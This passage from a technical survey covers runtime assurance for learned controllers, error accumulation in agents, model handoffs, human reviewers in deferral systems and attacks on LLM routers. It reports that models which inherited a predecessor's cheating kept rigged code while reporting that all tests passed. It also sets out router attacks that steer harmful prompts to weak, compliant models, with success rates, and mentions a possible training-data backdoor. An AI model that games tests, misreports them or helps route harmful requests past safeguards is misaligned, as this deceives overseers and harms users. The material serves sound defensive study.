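Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, give the definitions. A state, such as a position and a speed, is *admissible* if it violates no safety condition. The *recoverable set* $\mathcal{R}$ contains the admissible states from which the verified controller, if it takes over, will keep every future state admissible. If the next check is $T$ seconds away, the unverified controller may continue from state $x$ only if

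$$\text{Reach}(x, T) \subseteq \mathcal{R},$$

where $\text{Reach}(x, T)$ is the set of all states the system could reach before that check.

For example, suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at speed $v$ and is $d$ metres away from it. The verified controller only brakes, slowing the vehicle by $b = 5$ metres per second every second. The vehicle needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if $v^2/2b \le d$. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 40 metres.

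Checking only the current state isn't enough. Suppose the decision module checks every half second, and the unverified controller can accelerate at up to $a = 2$ metres per second squared. At 41 metres from the wall, the vehicle is still recoverable. Half a second of full acceleration later, it is 30.75 metres away and travelling at 21 metres per second, so it needs 44.1 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at 42 km/h. The correct condition includes the distance covered before the next check:

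$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} \le d.$$

At 20 metres per second, this requires 54.4 metres, or 42.8 metres if the module checks ten times a second. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the vehicle by only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 65.4 metres, so a rule calculated for a dry road would not prevent a crash.

The recoverable set depends on what the fallback can do, whereas the trusted regions in earlier sections depended on the record of the model that answers, so the unverified controller needs no record here. Even if it issued random commands, the vehicle would still stop in time, although it would make little progress. Better brakes would enlarge the region in which the controller may act.

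The set of recoverable states is harder to calculate for a system with many dimensions. One method that takes little computation finds an ellipsoid of recoverable states in advance, but it may leave out many others, so the fallback takes over too early. Another method calculates reachable states while the system runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that these runtime checks can replace verifying the fallback in advance.

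### How switching can make a stable system unstable

Two controllers that each work perfectly alone can fail when a router alternates between them. The control theorist Michael Branicky made the following pair a standard example. The state consists of two errors, $x$ and $y$, that should both go to zero, and a dot marks a rate of change per second:

$$\text{Controller 1:}\quad \dot{x} = -x + 10y,\quad \dot{y} = -100x - y$$

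$$\text{Controller 2:}\quad \dot{x} = -x + 100y,\quad \dot{y} = -10x - y$$

Under either controller, the state spirals in towards zero. Each full turn takes 0.2 seconds and reduces the errors by 18%. But controller 1's spiral is about three times as tall as it is wide, and controller 2's is the reverse.

If the router switches controllers whenever the state crosses an axis, controller 2 moves the state from $x = 0$ and $y = 1$ along its wide spiral to $x = 3.01$ and $y = 0$. Controller 1 then moves it along its tall spiral to $x = 0$ and $y = -9.05$. After one full turn, the state is 82 times as far from zero as it was at the start.

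One repair uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always falling while a given controller is active. For controller 1, $V_1 = 10x^2 + y^2$ works, and for controller 2, $V_2 = x^2 + 10y^2$. A *common* Lyapunov function falls under both controllers, so no sequence of switches can drive the state away from the target. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that such a function is necessary and sufficient for stability under arbitrary switching. Controllers 1 and 2 can't have one, because alternating between them makes the state diverge.

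The other repair is to require each controller to stay in charge for a minimum *dwell time* before the next switch. $V_1$ and $V_2$ each shrink by a factor of $e^{-2t}$ over $t$ seconds under their own controllers, and neither is ever more than ten times the other. A switch can therefore undo at most a tenfold reduction, which takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 = 1.15$ seconds to achieve. If every controller stays in charge for longer than that, the errors go to zero. A weaker condition, on the *average* dwell time, allows some quick switches if they are rare enough.

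A vehicle approaching a wall can't wait 1.15 seconds to brake, so a safety system must switch to the fallback immediately and can delay only the return to the unverified controller. The recoverable set also protects such a system, because the fallback takes over before the state is too far away for it to recover. The danger is greatest when designers trust two controllers only because each passed its own tests.

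### Learned controllers on real machines

Engineers now use this architecture, under the broader term *run-time assurance*, to let neural networks control physical systems. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested it on a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. A network trained to imitate demonstrations steers the robot, with two verified controllers as fallbacks. Whether a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so Jäger and colleagues computed in advance the set of recoverable states for each range of curvature. While driving, the robot treats a state as recoverable only if it belongs to every set relevant to the path ahead. This gives the network more freedom than a single set covering all possible bends would.

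A check before each command lets the network's command through if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted result. After a takeover, the network gets control back only when the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path, which prevents rapid switching at the border. Jäger and colleagues use a Lyapunov function for the fallback to justify returning control without a minimum dwell time. That function can't cover the unverified network, so the robot's safety depends on the check before each command.

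The system stayed within its safety limit when the researchers introduced faults, and it protected the physical robot from the network's mistakes. A check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. Looking one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the recoverable sets. For the real robot, the researchers had to use a more realistic simulation to choose how far to look ahead.

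Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, protected neural controllers for a balancing pendulum and a rover. They ran the network and a fallback controller in isolated parts of one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side could not disable the fallback. They had no equations covering every unsafe situation for the rover, so they used limits on things like speed and distance from obstacles. Such limits are easier to write down, but they don't prove that the rover can recover.

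The unverified controller can also be a person. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024 in which software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set limits. The software passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. Even in random trials, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 19%, so the case for safety depends mainly on the mathematics, and the flights serve to check that the equations fit the aircraft.

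The mathematics also assumes that the decision module has accurate information about the state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that if a safety filter and the controller it supervises share a corrupted camera feed, both can fail at the same time.

Even a correct filter may not give enough protection. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such checks concern the next manoeuvre, such as whether the car will hit something. A command can pass them all and still leave the car without the budget to reach its remaining checkpoints. The problem is worse for agents built on language models, because nobody has equations that predict the results of their actions.

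### How errors accumulate over a long task

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error. The chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be for a given accuracy per step. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and any error makes the whole task fail, the longest task that succeeds with probability $s$ has about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

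To keep the chance of any error in 50 steps below 5%, the error rate per step has to be at most about 0.1%. This limit is sufficient even if the errors are related, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. Certifying that rate takes about 3,000 error-free examples from the situations the agent actually reaches.

Those situations can be harder than a clean test suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words from the list arrived. Most models got the first step almost always right, but even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often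 the models made new ones at turn 100, even though the scoring did not penalise them for starting from a wrong total.

Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering were not. Agents can also run tests and correct themselves, so the 39.5% is the chance of making an error, not of failing the task. Multiplying accuracies may overestimate the chance of success for an agent that builds on its errors and underestimate it for one that finds and fixes them.

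### Routers that judge one step at a time

Many routers for agents choose a model again at every step. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) defines the ideal choice as the cheapest class of models that can handle the current step correctly, given everything that came before. This definition doesn't directly account for later steps. *AgentRouter* (2026) notes that the quality of a whole run doesn't split into a separate term for each step, because a weaker model's output becomes part of the next step's input.

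A step can also look trivial when the task is dangerous. An agent might read early on that a customer database has no backup, then have to run a clean-up script forty steps later. Running a script is easy, so a router that uses only the latest instruction would send the step to the cheapest model, which may not detect that the script deletes active accounts. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that practitioners have raised a similar question about how a router that scores each request separately tracks the stakes in a long session.

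A designer can handle this case by recording the highest stakes found so far and applying them to every later step. Risk that no single step reveals is harder to protect against. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how small deviations, such as a slightly relaxed constraint or a noisy search result, can add up to an unsafe outcome.

Some tasks can follow the Simplex design more closely. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, language-model agents make proposals, a rules engine decides whether to accept them, and validated programs such as numerical solvers are the fallback. Most writing and programming tasks have no validated program to take over, so the fallback is usually another language model.

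### Continuing what another model started

A model that takes over in the middle of a conversation has to build on text it didn't write. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by having one model write every turn but the last and another write the last. It tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations per benchmark. In one benchmark, the user adds requirements at each of three turns, and the conversation succeeds only if the model meets them all. GPT-5-nano's success rate was 13 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns than when GPT-5-nano had written them itself. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate was almost 8 points lower after turns written by GPT-5-nano than after its own.

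The difference was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Part of the gain may have come from a better model having handled the earlier requirements well. In a second benchmark, models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout, and they also sometimes kept a previous model's wrong answer instead of checking the passage again.

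*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawbacks of switching models over a whole coding task. A weaker model started repairing a program, and a stronger one then took over. The study paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, on 500 software problems. The table covers the problems that the weaker model was still working on at the switch, averaged over seven switching points.

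| Method | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 40 cents | 58.7% | 6 cents |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 72 cents | 83.7% | 47 cents |
| Switch, passing on the full history | 69.2% | 161 cents | 67.5% | 36 cents |
| Switch, passing on the weaker model's summary | 71.8% | 75 cents | 68.8% | 27 cents |
| Switch, passing on only the edited files | 72.4% | 81 cents | 79.7% | 50 cents |
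| Discard the work and start again with the stronger model | 79.2% | 90 cents | 83.7% | 51 cents |

Passing on the full history recovered less than half of the stronger model's advantage. With the Claude models, it also cost more than starting again from scratch. Even with the GPT models, starting again had a solve rate four points higher than passing on only the files, for one cent more. The figures for starting again combine separate runs of each model, which is reasonable because neither model receives anything from the other.

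The history helped when the switch went the other way, from a stronger model to a weaker one. When Sol started and Luna finished, they solved 81.0% of problems if Luna received the full history and 75.4% if it received only the files. Luna alone solved 63.6%. The Claude models showed the same pattern. The history seems to help the second model when the first is stronger and hurt it when the first is weaker.

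The kind of task also matters. When GPT models searched the web for an answer, switching to the stronger model with the full history recovered 96% of the stronger model's advantage, though starting again was still cheaper. Ganz and colleagues also fixed the switching points in advance. In practice, a cascade would switch when the first model seems to be struggling, so the histories it passes on may well contain more mistakes than those in the study.

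*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) seems to contradict the advice to drop a weaker model's history. KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent and gave its half-finished work to a successor, with or without a record of what the first agent had done. The record cut the median number of actions and observations the successor needed by 20% to 59%, and raised the share of solved problems by 1 to 15 percentage points. But all the models were open ones of roughly similar size, so none was likely to do much worse by following another's reasoning. The instructions also presented the record as evidence to verify, whereas in the full-history runs of Ganz and colleagues, the second model wasn't told that another model had written the history. Labelling inherited work as another model's may therefore help, though neither study tested this separately.

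### Inherited cheating and actions that can't be undone

Cheating by a previous model can be harder to spot than an unsolved problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a weaker model has cheated on a coding test or written a false record before the switch. The new model had to check the work, repair it and report the problem. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of the 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final program still contained the cheat.

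In one case, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input to satisfy a faulty test. Opus 5.5 said the test contained a typo, but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. Showing the new model exactly what the earlier model had changed helped far more with edited test files than with rigged code. Edited test files remained in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17, and rigged code remained in 16 of 24 instead of 22.

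In sessions they began themselves, the same five models passed at least 93% of tests of whether they would resist unsafe requests and report misconduct. Those pass rates don't carry over to sessions that another model began, just as a model's standalone selective risk doesn't carry over to the inputs a router sends it.

A model that starts the task again doesn't inherit the previous model's history. *SWE-Router* (2026) uses a weaker model's partial attempt only to decide whether that model should continue or a stronger one should restart from the original problem. Restarting requires a saved copy of the original files. As long as the agent has only edited files, restoring that copy undoes its changes. Restoring the copy can't undo sending an email, paying a supplier or deleting the only copy of a database. A weaker model can therefore work freely on a copy, but the router has to stop it before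 any action that can't be undone and have a trusted model or a person check the work so far.

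## People as one of the destinations

Many routed systems end with a person, who handles what no model is allowed to answer or approves actions that can't be undone. The formulas treat that person as one more expert with some chance of being right on each input. But a person can handle only so many cases a day, and Dang and colleagues point out that a clinician's accuracy may fall with fatigue. People may also judge a case differently when they know a machine passed it to them.

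### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests a day. Its models answer 840, and the router defers the other 160 to a reviewer who has time for 100. If the rest wait, the queue grows by 60 a day. After ten working days it holds 600 requests, and a new one waits six working days. If the reviewer instead gets through all 160 in an eight-hour day, the time for each falls from 4.8 minutes to 3, and the reviewer's accuracy as measured at the slower pace no longer applies.

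The router therefore has to choose which 100 requests to send. Suppose the 160 are of three kinds.

| Kind of request | Number per day | Model right | Reviewer right | Errors prevented per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | 60 | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| Missing facts | 60 | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Specialist topic | 40 | 60% | 85% | 25 |

If a router sends reviewers the 100 requests on which the model is least confident, it picks all 60 with missing facts and 40 with unclear wording. The reviews then prevent $60 \times 0.10 + 40 \times 0.40 = 22$ errors. Picking 100 requests at random would prevent 25, and picking those with the largest gain, namely all the unclear and specialist ones, would prevent 34.

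This is the earlier rule for two models, $p_2 - p_1 > c$, with the reviewer as the second model and $c$ raised until the reviewer has time for all the deferrals. Here any $c$ between 0.10 and 0.25 leaves exactly 100 deferrals.

That still leaves the 60 requests with missing facts. If the model answers them, the system makes about 71 errors in 1,000 answers (7.1%), compared with about 29 errors in 940 answers (3.1%) if it refuses them. When reviewers are short, a system with a limit on errors should therefore answer fewer requests. Lowering the models' thresholds on busy days instead would enlarge their trusted regions, and the designer would need a certificate for every threshold the system might use.

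Requests also arrive one at a time, so the router can't rank a whole day's requests before deciding which to defer. It has to use a threshold set from past traffic, and the number of deferrals will vary from day to day. If each of 1,000 daily requests has an independent 10% chance of deferral, more than 100 will reach the reviewer on almost half of all days. To keep such days to one in twenty, the designer has to aim for an average of about 85 deferrals a day. Real deferrals tend to come in bursts, for example after a product launch, so the margin should be larger.

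### Reviewers who see only the hard cases

A reviewer's record on ordinary cases, like a model's, is a poor guide to how they will do on the cases a router sends them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Wind or heat triggers most of these pictures, and the task is to decide whether each one shows an animal. On a sample with fewer empty pictures, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and an AI model 97.2%. Always picking whichever of the two was right would have given 99.4%.

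Bondi and colleagues built a router that deferred pictures with middling model scores, up to a cap on the share deferred. They chose a setting that deferred 1% of pictures, which they estimated would take people at most three hours a month instead of 302. They then showed 80 of the deferred pictures to each of 198 people recruited online. When told nothing about the model, these people were right only 58.4% of the time.

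The two human figures come from different people and different samples, so the difficulty of the pictures doesn't explain the whole drop. But the volunteers' record couldn't have ruled out such a result, because someone who gets 3.9% of all pictures wrong could still get every picture in the deferred 1% wrong.

People also tended to fail on the same pictures as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues had picked the 80 pictures so that the model was right on half of them. Among all the deferred pictures it was right on 57.7%, and in that mix people would be right about

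$$0.577 \times 66.3\% + 0.423 \times 50.5\% \approx 60\%$$

of the time. Sending the deferred pictures to these people would therefore have prevented only about two errors per hundred reviews.

### What the reviewer is told

The experiment was meant mainly to compare four ways of presenting a deferred picture. Each participant saw 20 pictures presented each way. The figures in the right-hand column follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

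| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral helped, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and looked more carefully, but showing them the model's prediction hurt. Compared with people who were told nothing, those who saw only the prediction did 5.1 points better on pictures the model got right and 8.7 points worse on pictures it got wrong. At those rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases. A router defers the cases where the model is least reliable, so the prediction is usually least useful on the cases people receive.

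The participants were not specialists, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern will hold for other tasks or for experts. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a harder task on professionals. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases, and asked how they would treat them. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause the condition, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment.

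Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, one randomly chosen group saw the AI's score for all three diseases. For the other group, the system hid the scores that were wrong, and a few that were right, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the diseases for which the system hid the score, or would have hidden it.

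| | No AI | Score shown | Told that the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI. Some may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Others may have concentrated on the diseases whose scores they could see. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group also contained more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

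The cases with no AI always came first, so some of the increase in missed treatments could come from clinicians tiring or hurrying later in the survey. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, and it shows that deferral prevented many unneeded treatments but made no difference to missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so their router caught every wrong score, while a real router would miss some.

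The result matters for most research on deferral because those studies never show a deferred case to a person. They use past human decisions and assume that people would have decided the same way after a deferral.

### CoDoC: choosing between AI and clinician from old records

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, relies on that assumption. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a router that can be added to any finished diagnostic AI. The router learns from the AI's confidence score $z$, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case.

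The designer sets a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for catching disease, which leaves $1 - \lambda$ for clearing healthy patients. Let $f_1(z)$ and $f_0(z)$ describe how common a score is among sick and healthy patients, and let $s(z)$ and $t(z)$ be the shares of sick and healthy patients with that score whom the clinician judges correctly. If the AI would clear a patient with score $z$, deferring is better when

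$$\lambda\, f_1(z)\, s(z) > (1 - \lambda)\, f_0(z)\,\bigl(1 - t(z)\bigr).$$

The left side counts sick patients whom the clinician would catch, and the right side counts healthy ones whom the clinician would wrongly flag. A matching rule applies when the AI would flag the patient. Under these rules, CoDoC usually defers to the clinician when the AI's score falls in a middle band. With few past cases, many different bands fit the records equally well, so CoDoC smooths the four estimates before comparing them. Smoothing beat a direct search for thresholds on the smallest dataset and made almost no difference on the large ones.

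The main test of CoDoC used the mammograms of 25,856 British women. In the UK, two radiologists read each scan, and a third may settle disagreements. That process caught 67.6% of the cancers that doctors confirmed within 39 months and correctly cleared 96.1% of women without cancer. In simulation, CoDoC let the AI decide about two thirds of the scans alone and sent the rest through the same process. It caught 68.3% of the cancers, correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, and cut readings per scan from 2.1 to 0.7.

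Deferral didn't always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems but didn't improve on the two most accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues then let the router choose up to ten separate bands of confidence scores and train on the test cases themselves. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on those two systems, so no rule based on their confidence scores would have made consulting the radiologists worthwhile.

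All of this evidence is retrospective. The radiologists whose opinions CoDoC used had read every scan, most of which were normal, without knowing about any deferral. Under CoDoC they would see only about a third of the scans, and a different share of those would show cancer. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the work "purely theoretical" and say that how clinicians interact with AI still has to be understood. The CoDoC study shows that old records can reveal where an AI and a clinician make different mistakes, but it can't measure how accurate clinicians would be on the cases CoDoC sends them.

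### MASAI: a randomised trial of routed screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, tested a router with radiologists at work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening guided by an AI risk score. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10, 7.2% of the total, went to two radiologists, and lower-scoring scans went to one. If the software failed to give a score, two radiologists read the scan.

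Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, on cancers that screening missed, in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

| | AI-guided reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
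| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-guided screening needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which this interval excludes.

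The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found, because the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. But Hernström and colleagues report that most were small invasive tumours, and that there was no increase in low-grade growths confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

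MASAI is good evidence that screening programs can use a risk score to decide which scans need a second radiologist without missing more cancers. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, because radiologists also saw the risk score while reading and, for scans scoring 8 or more, could display marks around suspicious areas. The trial's designers wanted the scores to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. Isolating the effect of routing would require another group of women whose scans were all read twice, with the same scores and marks available.

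In the wildlife experiment, showing people the prediction made them less accurate. This result may differ from MASAI's because MASAI's radiologists saw scores for all kinds of scans, including the many on which the AI was reliable, while the wildlife participants saw only pictures that their AI had deferred. The radiologists also didn't always follow the AI. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of those women.

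The trial also never let the AI decide alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan. It therefore isn't evidence for leaving two thirds of scans to the AI, as CoDoC would, nor did it test an error limit of the kind certified in earlier sections. It used one AI product and one make of scanner, in a Swedish programme that recalls few women. Its results are consistent with those of *PRAIM*, a German study of 463,094 women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, *PRAIM* found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. But it didn't assign women to the two groups at random.

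### When a person is a good fallback

People make a good fallback when they can find out something the models can't. A clinician can examine the patient or order another test, and a customer-service agent can ask the customer what they meant. In one of CoDoC's American tests, for example, the radiologists could also consult three-dimensional images, which the AI didn't have, and the AI had never been trained on patients from that population. The radiologists caught 50.0% of the cancers and the AI 48.3%, but CoDoC's combination of the two caught 56.9% with about the same share of false alarms.

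The case for sending a task to a person is much weaker when the person sees only what the model saw. The wildlife participants saw the same pictures as the model and tended to fail on the same ones. In the tuberculosis test, radiologists could add little to the two best AI systems. In the queue example, a request with missing facts still has a 60% chance of getting a wrong answer after review, so asking for the facts first would be better.

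Jabbour and colleagues argue against assuming that deferral is a safety mechanism, because it can change which errors people make as well as how many. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one. Overall accuracy was 55% and 62%, a difference that could be due to chance, so a designer who compared only those figures could have missed the increase in untreated patients.

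A person therefore needs the same kind of test as any other expert. The designer has to let the real reviewers decide deferred cases, with the message they will see and at the pace they will work, and then compare their decisions with a later outcome or an independent panel. The designer must also count the two kinds of error separately. In the opening example, the person got 4 of 100 deferred requests wrong. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the person's error rate on such requests is below 8.9%. The designer needs to measure the rate again if the message, the workload or the mix of deferred requests changes.

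## Attacks aimed at the router

Traffic can drift away from the calibration set by itself, but a person can also write or alter a request so that it reaches a particular model. The router is a tempting target because it reads every request and determines which model's safeguards apply. It is also usually the smallest model in the system, since a router that cost as much to run as the models it chooses between would save no money. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) added odd text to requests. The routers changed their decisions, but the language models mostly ignored the text and answered the question.

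### Three kinds of harm

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by their aim. An attack on costs sends easy requests to an expensive model. The attacker may want to run up the operator's bill, or may be a customer who wants better answers than they pay for. Suppose a service charges 2 cents a question because it expects to answer most questions with a cheap model, and its strong model costs 5 cents a question. The service loses 3 cents a question on a customer who always reaches the strong model.

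An attack on quality sends hard requests to a weak model. The attacker is usually someone other than the user who can alter the user's requests on the way. In an attack on safety, the user sends a harmful request and wants it to reach a model that will comply.

People can be targets too. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who steers cases to a partner paid per case, such as a particular specialist. An attacker could also swamp a reviewer with requests written to look doubtful. If the reviewer has time for 100 cases a day, 100 such requests would fill the day.

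### Why statistical guarantees don't cover an attacker

A certified error rate relies on exchangeability, which attackers break by choosing requests based on how the system handles them. In the opening example, model A answers 600 requests and gets 12 wrong. A user who finds one of those 12 can submit it a thousand times, and every answer will be wrong, even though A and its threshold haven't changed. More calibration data doesn't help, and reweighting the old examples fails because the attacker can then switch to another request.

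The adaptive threshold described earlier is an exception, since its bound holds wherever the requests come from. But an attacker can use it to deny service to everyone else. With an error limit of 5%, a step size of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.8, 22 consecutive wrong answers given with nearly full confidence push the threshold above 1, and the model then refuses every request. The threshold returns to 0.8 only after about 420 requests without an error.

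Attackers can also target a router through its training data. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that if a system retrains its router on live traffic, someone who submits enough carefully chosen requests may be able to bias later versions.

### How often attacks succeed

Shafran and colleagues named the property these attacks violate *control plane integrity*. An operator sets a policy for where requests should go, such as sending at most half of them to the expensive model. The router has integrity if users can't break that policy through the requests they submit.

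Researchers tested four open routers, setting each to send about half of its requests to the stronger of two models. An attacker who knew the router's inner workings could move 73% to 100% of the weak model's requests to the strong one, depending on the router and the benchmark. An attacker who could practise only on a different router moved 16% to 82% of the weak model's MMLU exam questions. The answers generally got no worse. On grade-school mathematics, where the strong model was much better, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Users are therefore unlikely to complain, and the operator may notice the attack only from a higher bill.

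In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried the same attacks on commercial routers with 72 open-ended questions. On Unify, 79% to 91% of the weak model's requests moved to the strong model, and costs rose by a factor of 1.7. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 added texts sent every question to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, while the others had no effect. On NotDiamond, only 13% to 21% of requests moved. All three products may have changed since.

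Zhang and colleagues tested the same four open routers for all three harms, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. They conclude that attacks succeed more than 80% of the time on average, but this figure holds only for the attacks on costs. The table covers attacks in which the attacker could see the router's scores. It shows how many requests moved to the attacker's preferred model, counting only those that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The cost and quality columns use grade-school mathematics, and the safety column uses 250 harmful prompts.

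| Router | Cost: moved to strong model | Quality: moved to weak model | Safety: moved to weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Similarity to past questions | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Language model (Llama-3-8B) | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% |
| Average | 93.3% | 62.7% | 42.3% |

When the attacker couldn't see the scores, the averages were 68%, 41% and 31%. That attack still used the four routers under test to select its material, so a true outsider might do worse. Zhang and colleagues think the attacks on costs work best because added text makes a request look more complex, which pushes it towards the strong model. Some attacks meant to push requests away from the strong model instead sent more of them to it.

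The damage also depends on how different the two models are. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the harmful prompts and Mixtral to 76%. If a share $w$ of these prompts goes to Mixtral, the system's rate of harmful answers is

$$0.104\,(1 - w) + 0.76\,w.$$

The formula gives 43% when each model receives half of the prompts. Under attack, the matrix factorisation router sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral. At that share, the formula gives 73.5%, and Zhang and colleagues measured 73.4%.

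### Harmful requests that reach weak models without an attack

The 43% is four times GPT-4o's own rate, even without an attack on the router. Kassem and colleagues found routers that did worse. They gave three open routers 50 harmful requests and a choice between GPT-4o, which complied with none of them, and Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them. The routers sent only 4%, 8% and 48% of the requests to GPT-4o, so choosing a model at random would have been safer than using any of them. A system using the first router would have complied with 96% of the requests.

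Of the 48 requests that router sent to Mistral-7B, 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data. Kassem and colleagues suggest that this could be a backdoor, a weakness that someone plants through the data. There may be an innocent explanation, since some of the people whose preferences trained the router may have liked a weak model's compliance better than a strong model's refusal.

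Kassem and colleagues also tested two routers on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models. The router for Meta's models sent 69% of the harmful requests to the larger model, and the one for Anthropic's models sent 10%. A low share is not necessarily dangerous, because the smaller Anthropic model may refuse such requests as reliably as the larger one, but they don't report whether it did.

All the open routers in these three studies come from one project, RouteLLM, and the models behind them are now old. The studies show that routers can have this weakness, but not how common it is in current systems.

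### Detectors in front of the router

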